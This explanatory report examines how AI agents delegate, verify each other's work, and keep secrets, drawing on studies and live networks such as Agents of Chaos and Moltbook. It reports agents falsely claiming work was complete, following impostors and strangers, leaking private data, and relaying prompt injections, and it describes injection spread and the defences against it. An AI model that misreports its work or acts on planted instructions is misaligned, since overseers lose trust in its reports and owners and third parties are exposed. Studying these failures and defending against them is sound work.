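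Even an accurate record is useful only if the agent reading it draws the right conclusion. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could identify the most reliable of four peers from their past interactions, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, most models succeeded more than 90% of the time. On GPQA, a harder set of science questions, strong models such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash exceeded 85%, while two small Qwen models scored between 40% and 52.5%. An agent running on a small model may therefore miss warning signs that one running on a larger model would notice.

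Recognising a reliable partner is different from deciding how far to rely on it. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios with imperfect partners. In each scenario, a model made three decisions in turn, such as whether to delegate a job, check the partner's work, help the partner or take over. The prompts included the costs and the rules that determined how well the partner performed, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

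GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios. The other models ranged from 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B to 81.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One common mistake was paying for protection that wasn't worth its price. In one scenario, the best choice was a basic contract after a partner had succeeded and a contract that paid by performance after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 responded to the evidence but were too cautious in both cases, choosing the performance contract after a success and an even safer, guaranteed contract after a failure.

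They also bought too many tests. A test is worth buying only if its result could improve a later decision by more than the test costs. If only one hotel in Trieste has rooms left and the friends will book it anyway, a €10 report on its reliability is wasted money. Chu and Huang included 32 scenarios in which skipping an optional test was the best choice. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models bought 108 unnecessary tests in total, 61 of which would have had no value even if free.

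The models also made the opposite mistake of skipping some tests that were worth buying. Labels may affect their judgement too. Chu and Huang cite work by Sun and colleagues, who found that people and language models trusted the same text more when it was labelled as written by a human.

In these experiments, most models were more often too cautious than too trusting when they paid for checks. This is weak evidence about how Hannah's agent would treat a dishonest hotel, because Chu and Huang explained in their prompts how each partner's performance worked. A real stranger can forge its ratings, misrepresent its skills and argue against being checked. A model that pays for too many checks when it knows the odds might still believe a stranger that lies persuasively about them.

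## What makes a delegation safe?

Hannah's agent has now identified who runs the broker's agent and what that agent may do. It still has to decide whether to hand over the booking, on what terms, and how to tell whether the broker has done the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by three Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a framework for such decisions, from first assessing a task to determining who is responsible for the result. The paper reports no experiments, but other researchers have tested some of the steps, particularly how handoffs lose information, how honestly agents report their work and how well models check that work.

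### Assessing the task

The framework lists eleven characteristics of a task. Three of them matter throughout: criticality (how much harm a failure would do), reversibility (whether anyone can undo the result) and verifiability (how hard and expensive the result is to check).

A hotel booking is easy to verify. Hannah's agent can look up the reference in the hotel's own system and compare the dates, price and cancellation terms with her request. This takes seconds and works even if the broker's agent is careless or dishonest. Advice on which part of Trieste is safe to walk around at night is harder to verify. Hannah's agent would need crime figures, local knowledge and a decision about what she means by "safe". Even an uneventful weekend would prove little, since most visitors to a risky area come home unharmed.

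Easy verification matters most because the delegator then needs to know less about the delegate. If Hannah's agent can spot a bad booking at once and cancel it free of charge, a poor choice of broker only means trying again. If it can't check the result, it has to rely on the broker's reputation, with all the weaknesses of ratings. Agents also tend to be worse at tasks that are hard to check. Reid and colleagues point out that agents do well in software engineering because programs can test the output and reveal errors quickly, which also gives developers a good signal for training. They struggle most in fields without quick checks, such as law.

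Tomašev and colleagues turn this into a rule called "contract-first decomposition". A system should delegate a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely, and should otherwise split the task until it can verify each part. An agent could split the question about safety into reported thefts by district, street lighting and the time of the last tram, and give a source for each. But Hannah still has to decide how much risk she accepts, and splitting the question further can't make that decision verifiable. For tasks that depend on such judgments, the framework falls back on highly trusted delegates or close human involvement.

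### Choosing a delegate and agreeing terms

Hannah's agent can do the job itself, give it to a subagent whose abilities it knows, return to an agent it has worked with before, or try an unfamiliar one. Tomašev and colleagues propose having candidates bid for the task and weighing cost, speed, quality and privacy together. An unfamiliar agent that charges less may need so much supervision that it costs more overall than a familiar one.

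*Software Delegation Contracts* (2026), a study of coding agents, divides the terms into four parts that also suit a booking:

| Part of the contract | For the rooms in Trieste |
|---|---|
| Task | Three single rooms, 13 to 16 May, at most €90 each a night |
| Authority | Reserve but not pay, and only with free cancellation |
| Work package | The confirmation and a reference that the hotel's system recognises |
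| Acceptance | Hannah's agent looks up the reference, then Hannah reads the terms |

Most coding agents work without such a document. Their contract is implicit in a prompt, some permissions and the code reviewer's habits. A2A has a similar gap, because a delegate can mark its own task "completed" without proof. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a new field in which the delegator states what evidence it will require, so that an agent that can't supply it declines the job before starting. They also want terms that protect the delegate, such as compensation if Hannah cancels.

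### What handoffs lose

Good delegation terms help only if they reach the agent that does the work. *AgentAsk* (2025) classified 824 errors that arose when one agent passed information to another. The examples here are invented.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted result | 36.8% | A price of €85 becomes €58 |
| Missing information | 29.1% | The limit of €90 never reaches the hotel's agent |
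| Ambiguous reference | 27.3% | "The second weekend" could mean either of two dates |
| Wrong agent for the job | 6.8% | An agent that handles flights receives the hotel request |

The shares show which errors were most common but don't measure how often handoffs fail. Some losses also begin before the handoff. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a coding subagent sometimes failed because the orchestrator had left out a requirement, and sometimes because the orchestrator had never asked the user about it.

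A handoff can also mention a condition without making clear that it is binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* with simulated office tasks, such as sending a document that still lacked security approval. One model call correctly identified the obstacle, another wrote a handoff, and a third chose an action after reading the handoff but not the full policy. When the handoff stated the obstacle directly, no agent took a forbidden action. When it left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out, it weakened the condition in 76.7% of cases, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 60.8%. One such handoff called the approval "a formality". Summarising through several stages weakened the condition in 97.2% of cases but led to a forbidden action in only 31.9%.

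Sun and colleagues then repaired a set of damaged handoffs by adding an instruction to stop, the missing requirement, the person who could grant it, and a permitted alternative. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the last agent to check its authorisation instead reduced them to 1.6%, but left the handoff damaged for anyone who used it later.

These percentages don't show how often ordinary handoffs go wrong, because the researchers chose forms of handoff likely to weaken a condition, and the last agent had instructions not to stop for mere caveats. The repair is still useful for the trip. Given "Hannah prefers free cancellation", the broker's agent might book a cheaper, non-refundable room. "Do not book a non-refundable room unless Hannah approves it; otherwise hold a refundable one" is much harder to misread.

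Forwarding the whole conversation would preserve the condition, but it would also reveal things the friends want to keep private. It also may not improve the work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a summary loses information, but a long text can cause the next agent to make mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to copy the binding conditions word for word and summarise the rest.

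### When agents report unfinished work as done

Hannah's agent can't watch the hotel's agent directly. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the broker's agent monitor the hotel's agent and pass on a signed report, while Hannah's agent judges how well the broker's agent does that monitoring. A signed report can still be inaccurate, as a signed agent card can.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, for example to audit the code of a billing service. Every collection was short enough for the model to take in at once, and a file counted as read if the agent saw a single line unique to it. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They admitted the gap in only 19.6% of the incomplete reviews, claimed to have read everything in 52.8%, and didn't mention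 the gap in the rest. Claude Opus 5 did best, but 59% of its incomplete reviews were misleading.

Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring six of the models to use subagents made their reviews more complete but their reports no more honest. When a review with subagents was still incomplete, the final report didn't disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are probably lower for easy jobs.

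Customer-service agents make similar claims about bookings and refunds. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' closing messages with the company's database in 9,876 simulated conversations. In the airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed conversations, or about one in ten of all conversations. In telecoms, they did so in only 3% of failed conversations. The simulated telecoms customer could check the result independently, which may have discouraged or exposed false claims, but Advani studied only one business of this kind and can't rule out other explanations.

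A report can also mislead when much of it is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edited code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded to the wrong place, so the change it was supposed to update still lacked the new code. Similarly, a broker's agent could obtain a real reference number for rooms at a different hotel in the same chain.

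Such failures are hard to notice because nothing crashes. In *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75% of failures in teams of agents were silent, meaning the team returned a plausible but unusable answer without an error message.

### Checking a chain of handoffs

Suppose a booking passes through five handoffs, each of which succeeds 95% of the time. The chance that all five succeed is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Now suppose a check after each handoff catches four in five errors, and someone corrects those errors before the next handoff. The error rate at each handoff falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all five succeed rises to 0.99⁵, or 95%.

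*Maat* (2026) warns that this kind of multiplication is useful only for intuition, because errors in a chain aren't independent. If one agent writes down the wrong weekend, later agents may treat it as settled and base a consistent itinerary, invoice and calendar entry on it. Checking at each handoff can catch the mistake before anyone builds on it.

The 95% figure is also too high if the worker and the checker run on the same model. A checker that misreads Hannah's cancellation deadline the same way the worker did will approve the wrong booking. If the checker shares half of the worker's mistakes, and so misses them, but catches four in five of the rest, it catches only 40% of all errors.

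| Check after each handoff | Errors left at each handoff | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 77% |
| Catches four errors in five | 1% | 95% |
| Same model, shares half the mistakes | 3% | 86% |
| Any number of checks by that model | at least 2.5% | at most 88% |

The one-half is an assumption, but experiments support the general effect. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had produced them. Models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was.

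Adding checkers can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. If each of three checkers has a 60% chance of accepting a certain wrong answer, a majority will accept it about 65% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that adding judges can have this effect when they share blind spots. Tomašev and colleagues propose paying several agents for agreeing with the majority, which has the same weakness. They separately warn about relying on too few underlying models.

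A better worker can also make a checker less effective. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as workers with 15 as checkers and found that wrong answers from stronger models were harder for checkers to reject. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones built a coherent argument on an early mistake. A company that upgrades the worker's model therefore needs to remeasure its checker's error rate.

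Advani's results suggest that asking a model to read the record is a poor way to catch false claims of success. If staff reviewed only the 10% of conversations ranked most suspicious, the best model judge would catch 13% of the false claims, barely more than random selection. A simple classifier based on word patterns would catch 72%, but half of its warnings would be false alarms and it would need examples from each new type of business. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave too much weight to confident closing messages, which false claims also contain. They were not the latest models even then, so newer ones may do better.

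The wording of the check also affects how many errors it catches. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models detected missing steps in a chain of reasoning. They caught 31% with a general instruction and 79% with a list of error types, at the same rate of false alarms. Hannah's agent should therefore compare the confirmation with each of her conditions instead of asking another model whether it looks right. Looking up the booking in the hotel's system is better still, because the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment of the broker's message.

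### When the work fails

In the framework, the response to a failure depends mainly on whether it can be reversed. If the hotel's agent stops answering before it has confirmed anything, Hannah's agent can withdraw the request and turn to a backup named in the contract. If the broker's agent has already made a non-refundable booking for the wrong weekend, a replacement agent might only add a second booking, so the system should stop and ask a person. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest waiting periods and rising fees to keep a task from being passed repeatedly between barely qualified agents.

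Some failures are discovered too late for this. In the framework, a task counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within an agreed period and puts up a deposit. If that period ends in April and the friends learn on 13 May that they have no rooms, the broker's reputation suffers but it keeps its deposit. For a booking, the period would have to run past the arrival date.

Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" to keep somebody answerable. At set points in a delegation chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask its human principal for new authority. Software can't pay compensation, so in practice the company behind the agent would have to accept the liability. A person asked for new authority also needs enough information and time to refuse. Otherwise they are only there to take the blame, which the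 paper calls being a "moral crumple zone". The rules for reassignment, disputes and liability are all untested proposals.

### When checks cost more than they save

Safeguards such as bids, deposits and dispute panels could take more effort than the delegation saves, especially for a simple task like reserving a restaurant table. Tomašev and colleagues accept this and describe a "complexity floor", below which an agent should skip the procedure and simply act. They propose light checks for routine work and thorough ones for critical tasks.

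The value of a check depends on the stakes. In the earlier figures, 5% of bookings contain an error and a check catches four in five, so it prevents a loss in 4% of cases. For a non-refundable €765 booking, that saves €30.60 on average, so a €2 check is worth buying if it happens before the agent commits. If the friends can cancel free of charge and an error costs them only €20 in trouble, the same check saves 80 cents on average and isn't worth buying.

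*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that people get this protection by approving rules instead of every action. An agent could act alone if it was confident enough that an action met the rules, and more severe actions would require more confidence. Hannah might let her agent hold any refundable room under €90 but require it to ask before giving up the right to cancel. This approach would still depend on the agent's estimate of its own confidence, which language models often get wrong.

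Scaling checks to the stakes also works only if someone can see the stakes. Tomašev and colleagues note that a malicious user can split a harmful job into parts that each look innocent. Even in honest delegation, an agent that only reserves a room may not know that the hotel charges a no-show fee. Competition adds pressure to skip checks, because agents that skip them are faster and cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want mandatory checks for some tasks, such as financial transactions, and a minimum level of reliability for users who can't afford thorough checks.

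## What has gone wrong in live networks?

Much of the evidence about agents that work together comes from simulations, in which researchers decide who takes part and what each side wants. In early 2026, researchers could also study agents with different owners in two live settings: an experiment in which people tried to mislead six agents, and Moltbook, a public social network for agents that soon claimed 1.5 million members. Neither had much of a shared framework, so both were closer to open environments than to federated networks.

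### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of agents. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions, and it ran around the clock on its own rented machine. It could send email, chat on the messaging service Discord and run commands. Its memory was kept in text files, including daily logs and notes about its personality, its owner and how it should work. The agent could edit all these files, so something a person told it could change how it behaved days later. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

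The agents were less independent than this suggests, because people started most of what they did. OpenClaw, the software behind the agents, can wake an agent every 30 minutes to look for work, but scheduled tasks often failed.

### Strangers, impostors and false reports

Several agents carried out requests from people who had no authority over them. Mira and Doug listed files, ran commands and transferred data for one such researcher, as long as the request didn't look harmful. Ash gave another researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, after being told that time was short, and then handed over the text of nine. Security researchers call a program in Ash's position a "confused deputy" because it uses its own access on behalf of someone who has none. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with its owner but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

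Ash could also mistake a stranger for its owner. When a researcher took the owner's display name on Discord, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, where it had no record of that conversation, it accepted the same name as proof of identity. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let the impostor reassign administrative access. In a later test, another impostor had Ash email an invented accusation against a named person to its whole mailing list. Storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions would have helped on Discord. This is harder to do for email and phone, where the agent may have no equivalent ID to check.

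One case shows how bad practice can pass between agents. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added special days with their own rules, which Ash followed. It sent Flux a manipulative email intended to make Flux shut down, and removed people from the server when the researcher asked it to enforce a list of bans. Ash also sent Jarvis the link without being told to, which gave whoever controlled the document a way to influence Jarvis too.

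Ash also reported work it hadn't done. A researcher who wasn't its owner told it a secret by email, then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting the whole account, and the researcher agreed. Ash then claimed that the reset was complete and the secret was gone, but it had wiped only the email software on its own machine. The owner could still see the message on the email provider's website and had to reinstall the software before Ash could use email again.

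Two agents can have problems together that neither would have alone. A researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, which isn't many, but their instructions included no condition for stopping. In another conversation, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. Ash correctly identified the confusion but didn't intervene.

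The paper also describes other failures. Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number but disclosed the entire email that contained it. About ten emails with large attachments overwhelmed Doug and Mira's mail server. Quinn's answers on politically sensitive subjects broke off with an error from the model's provider. Ash published researchers' names without their consent, then gave in to one demand for amends after another until it agreed to leave the server. In one successful case out of the eleven, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and they worked around the differences between their machines.

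### What the agents resisted

Shapira and colleagues also report five cases in which the agents did not comply. One agent refused to post an announcement that contained hidden instructions for other agents, and rejected more than fourteen messages with fake administrator commands. Another refused to forge an email's sender. The agent Jarvis, which had disclosed private emails, refused to alter them.

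A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Doug and Mira correctly rejected the email, but their method was poor. They messaged the owner's Discord account to ask whether it was genuine, although an impostor in control of the account would also have said yes. Each then treated the other's agreement as further confirmation.

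They handled another request better. A researcher asked both agents to move a file. Mira did so, but Doug refused. When they later exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to explore their systems, and they agreed to be more careful. Agents that share experience can therefore spread a warning as easily as a compromised set of rules.

The study shows that these failures are possible, but not how often they happen. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded, and the paper doesn't document every unsuccessful attempt. Readers therefore can't tell an attack that worked once in a hundred tries from one that always worked. For the same reason, the study can't be used to rank the models. Both takeovers involved Ash, but its model, its setup or the number of attempts could explain that.

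A low success rate per attempt would not make an agent safe if attackers could keep trying. If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries twenty times has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of succeeding at least once. To be useful, a success rate would therefore have to be reported with the number of attempts an agent allows before it blocks the sender or alerts its owner.

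### How many agents did Moltbook have?

Moltbook, a discussion site resembling Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post, while people watched. It attracted worldwide attention with posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete.

By 31 January, Moltbook reported almost 1.5 million agents. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could use a simple program to register unlimited agents, and the site had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI.

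Most of the registered agents did nothing visible. Riegler and Gautam collected nearly half of the posts from the first 72 hours for Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026). They found 8,827 agents that had posted, 0.6% of the number Moltbook claimed. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) covered the first fourteen days and found 55,932 active agents, of which 9,838 had posted at least five times.

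### Who was directing them?

It can be hard to tell whether an agent is acting on its own. *Agents of Chaos* describes an owner who shut down an agent to stop what looked like an endless exchange with another agent, then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

Li tried to separate the two on Moltbook by timing. An OpenClaw agent on the site woke at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, whereas a person could tell it to post at any moment. Li therefore measured how irregular each account's posts were:

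irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced.

| Irregularity | Li's reading | Share of the 9,838 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
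| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

These are shares of accounts, not posts, so they don't show how much of the content people directed. Irregular timing also can't show whether a person dictated a post or only told the agent to write something. An agent that posts on a perfectly regular schedule may still be following its owner's instructions about what to say.

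Li's main check on the method came from a 44-hour shutdown in which Moltbook reset every agent's access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents themselves. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, well above the usual share. Li takes this as evidence that people were closely involved with those accounts. But the shutdown could have made regular agents look irregular, unless the calculation left it out. An agent with nine gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours would score 1.5 and be classed as human-influenced.

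Li traced six viral themes on Moltbook to their origins and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four led back to accounts with signs of human involvement, one followed a suggestion built into the platform, and one was mixed. A few operators also produced much of the activity. Four accounts coordinated their timing to within a second and wrote 32% of all comments until Moltbook intervened.

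Agents on Moltbook interacted much less than the headlines implied. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents barely adapted to one another and formed no lasting consensus. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of how well agents cooperate, but better evidence of what happens when many agents read text from strangers.

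### An open database

Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had written none of the site's code and had left it to AI. Wiz found that the site's database lacked rules on who could read or change it. Anyone who found a key in the site's public code could obtain the access keys of 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some conversations contained keys to accounts with other companies, so the damage could extend beyond Moltbook.

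An intruder with an agent's key could post under its name. The database also let outsiders edit existing posts, so an intruder could have turned a harmless post that agents had already read into an attack on the next reader. Moltbook began repairs within two hours of Wiz's first message on 31 January, but needed several rounds. The first repair stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive records, but Wiz could still change a post. Moltbook closed the last known gap about an hour and a half later.

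Meta confirmed on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook, which by then claimed about 2.8 million agents, for an undisclosed price. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta's AI research unit. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* quotes an internal post in which Meta's Vishal Shah praised the team for creating a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". This description is odd because Moltbook had been unable to tell an agent from a person with a script, though a working registry of this kind would be valuable. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* reported that existing users could stay temporarily. Meta disclosed no long-term plans for the site at the time, and it is unclear what happened to it later.

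### How an instruction can spread

Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempted prompt injections in 19,802 Moltbook posts (2.6%), 60 of them from one account. They conclude in their abstract that such manipulation is "effective and scalable", but they didn't count how many agents obeyed, and their methods section doesn't explain how they identified the attempts. The figure is still good evidence that people will attack agents in a public place. Riegler has since described people manipulating the bots as well as bots manipulating each other, according to Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*.

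*When Agents Talk* (2026) examined 228,684 Moltbook posts over seventeen days and classed 18.28% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. That category is much wider than prompt injection, and a language model helped with the classification, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't show that attacks increased.

An injection can spread because one agent's output becomes another's input. Suppose somebody hides an instruction in a review of a hotel in Trieste. Hannah's agent reads the review, treats the hidden text as an instruction, and includes it in a summary for Joe's and Wen's agents. Those agents may trust the summary more than an anonymous review because it comes from a friend's agent. If one of them forwards it to the broker, the instruction can reach hotels that never saw the original page. An agent may also reword the instruction when passing it on, so a filter that looks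 for the original wording will miss it.

Each company sees only a small part of this. The company behind Hannah's agent might notice one unexpected request, the broker might notice a strangely worded note, and a hotel might see its agent contact an unfamiliar address. Any of these could be an ordinary glitch. To recognise an attack, somebody would have to combine records from several companies, which often have no shared way to trace a request.

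In a simple model, whether an instruction keeps spreading depends on how many other agents each compromised agent compromises on average. If it sends the instruction to k new agents, and each obeys with probability p, that average is k × p. With ten recipients and a 20% chance of obeying, the average is two, so a single compromised agent leads to an expected total of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 after five steps. A filter that stops three quarters of the successful attacks lowers the average to 0.5 and keeps the expected total below two, so an imperfect filter can contain an outbreak.

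This assumes that agents fail independently, which is unlikely if many of them run on the same model. An attack text that works on one may work on nearly all of them. Using different models across the network would probably slow such an attack, but members would have to test more combinations.

### Where the defences act

Reid and colleagues recommend several defences against spreading injections. They act at different points, and a member can apply only some of them alone.

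| When it acts | Defence | Who applies it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents go live | Test how an attack on one agent affects the others | The members together | It requires access to a realistic copy of the network |
| When text arrives | Remove hidden text and flag likely instructions | Each member | Reworded instructions may get through |
| Before an agent acts on the text | Have a separate agent with no permissions paraphrase it | Each member | The paraphrase may lose important details |
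| When an agent acts | Give it few tools and permissions | Each member | An attacker can still misuse those it has |
| When an agent contacts another | Allow only approved agents and monitored channels | The network | An open environment has nobody to enforce this |
| After someone finds an attack | Trace it through tags that record where each piece of data came from | The network | Every member has to preserve the tags |

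Paraphrasing can break up a hidden instruction, but it can also weaken a binding condition, as some handoffs did in Sun and colleagues' tests. A network could reduce this conflict by keeping binding conditions in fixed fields and paraphrasing only the surrounding free text.

Filters can't solve the problem completely. Shapira and colleagues point out that a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, so it can't reliably tell them apart. Permissions and approved channels limit the damage when a model mistakes data for instructions.

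There is still little evidence of large outbreaks. In *Agents of Chaos*, a compromised document passed from Ash to Jarvis. On Moltbook, nobody measured whether any of the 506 attempts spread. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which attacks reach unrelated organisations within hours.

### Which faults need more than one agent?

One way to sort these failures is by whether they could have happened without other agents. The mistake with Moltbook's database could have happened on any website, and developers already know how to prevent it. Other agents also weren't needed for the attacks Fortune (2026) reported, in which 14 fake add-ons for OpenClaw posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected users' computers, much as fake apps have done for years.

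| Fault | Could it happen without other agents? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook's open database | Yes | Standard access rules |
| Fake add-ons | Yes | Checking add-ons before publishing them |
| Ash accepting a display name as proof | Yes | Checking a permanent ID or a credential |
| Ash reporting a deletion that failed | Yes | Looking in the mailbox |
| Ash sending Jarvis a compromised document | No | Letting only an agent's owner change its rules |
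| Doug and Mira taking each other's agreement as confirmation | No | A check that doesn't depend on the disputed account |
| Ash and Flux replying to each other for nine days | No | A limit on the number of messages |

Flux's confusion about its own messages is harder to classify. It arose while two agents shared a channel, but clearer message labels might have prevented it.

Ordinary faults can do more harm when agents interact. Someone who secretly edits a post on a conventional forum can mislead its readers, but on Moltbook an attacker could also have used the edited post to give instructions to thousands of agents, some of which had access to their owners' email and files. Fixing the database would have prevented these edits, though an attacker could still have put instructions in a new post.

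Testing agents one at a time will miss some faults that arise when they interact. An agent that answers every message with a follow-up question may pass a test with a human user, because the user eventually stops replying. Two such agents can keep replying to each other until somebody notices.

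## Can an agent keep secrets while working with others?

To plan the trip to Trieste, Joe's agent has to tell the other agents which weekends suit him, but it doesn't have to mention that he has hospital appointments on two of the others. It could reveal the appointments without any attacker, just by explaining why he can't travel. Context leakage occurs when information that an agent holds for one principal becomes visible to someone who doesn't have permission to see it.

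### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, under which a disclosure is proper if it follows the norms of the setting in which someone originally shared the information. Those norms cover who tells what to whom, about whom, and for what purpose. A doctor may describe a patient's illness to a specialist who will treat it, but not to the patient's employer.

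| Information | Proper disclosure | Improper disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Hannah's €500 limit | To her agent and the broker, to find a trip she can afford | To the group, or from the broker to a hotel that could raise its price to match |
| Joe's hospital appointments | To his agent, to rule out two weekends | To the other friends, who need only the dates |
| Wen's willingness to pay more for quiet | To his agent, to compare rooms | To a hotel that has not yet quoted a price |

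The theory doesn't settle every case, because people disagree about the norms. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) wrote 265 workplace scenarios and labelled each fact by whether the task called for it and which colleagues were allowed to see it. When IT specialists reviewed a sample, they agreed with 86.5% of the labels about the task and 80.6% of those about colleagues. An agent that always followed the labels would therefore still sometimes share a fact that one of these specialists would have kept private.

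### Losing track of whose fact it is

A chatbot usually serves one person at a time, and that person is allowed to see nearly everything in the conversation. Its developers train it to use whatever helps answer the question. An agent planning a group trip receives facts about Hannah, Joe and Wen in the same stream of text. Unless the surrounding software labels each fact with its owner and permitted readers, the model has to work these out. This may be one reason models lose track of whose information they hold, though the studies discussed here measure leakage and don't test the role of training.

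Gupta and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. In their scenarios, coworkers share a system of agents that assigns work, schedules events or makes similar decisions. Written rules determine the correct decision, and an agent can always reach it without using private facts. The researchers gave one agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, access to everything and strongly instructed it to protect privacy. They then checked which private facts it included in its notes for the decision.

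| Type of private fact | Share included |
|---|---|
| Personal facts unrelated to the task | 0.2% |
| Private details attached to a fact the task required | 35.7% |
| Facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision | 42.9% |

The model almost always left out obviously irrelevant facts and made most of its mistakes with facts that seemed useful. Joe's medical reason belongs in the second row because it comes with the dates the group needs. Jarvis made a similar mistake in *Agents of Chaos* with the email that contained a Social Security number.

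### Leaks between one person's own agents

A person may have separate agents for health, money and social life. Wang and Jiang (2026) built AgentSocialBench, a set of 352 simulated scenarios, to test whether such agents keep information within its proper area and what happens when they deal with other people's agents. In one scenario, Sarah is having chemotherapy and her friends are planning a hike. Her health agent has to tell her social agent enough to choose a suitable trail. Saying that Sarah prefers short, shaded trails leaks nothing, mentioning "medical reasons" counts as a partial leak, and mentioning chemotherapy counts as a full one.

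The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged what had leaked. The table gives the range across the eight models with no added privacy rules.

| Setting | Private facts fully or partly leaked |
|---|---|
| One person's agents working across areas of life | 40–67% |
| An agent talking to another person for its user | 21–30% |
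| Two people's agents working together | 14–29% |
| Several people's agents in a group chat | 16–30% |
| A coordinator collecting information from several people | 6–20% |
| Agents competing for something, such as a job for their users | 8–10% |

In a further group of scenarios, agents had different sharing rules for close contacts, friends, acquaintances and strangers. They followed these rules almost perfectly.

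Agents may be less guarded with others that serve the same person, but two features of the test also help explain the ranking. First, a diagnosis can count as leaked when one of Sarah's agents repeats it to another, even if her friends never learn of it. Second, the standard prompts differed, which may account for some of the difference between the settings. The coordinator's prompt forbade it to pass one participant's private information to another, and competing agents were told not to share their users' secrets. A person's own agents were told only to be responsible with information and to share whatever was useful for the task.

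Models that completed more tasks tended to leak more. GPT-5 Mini leaked the least between one person's agents, at 40%, but completed only 68% of tasks across all settings. Kimi K2.5 leaked the most, at 67%, and completed 93%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than this pattern suggests, with 50% leakage and 94% of tasks completed.

### Clean answers and leaky messages

Checking an agent's final answer can miss what it told other agents along the way. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned a harmless appointment confirmation.

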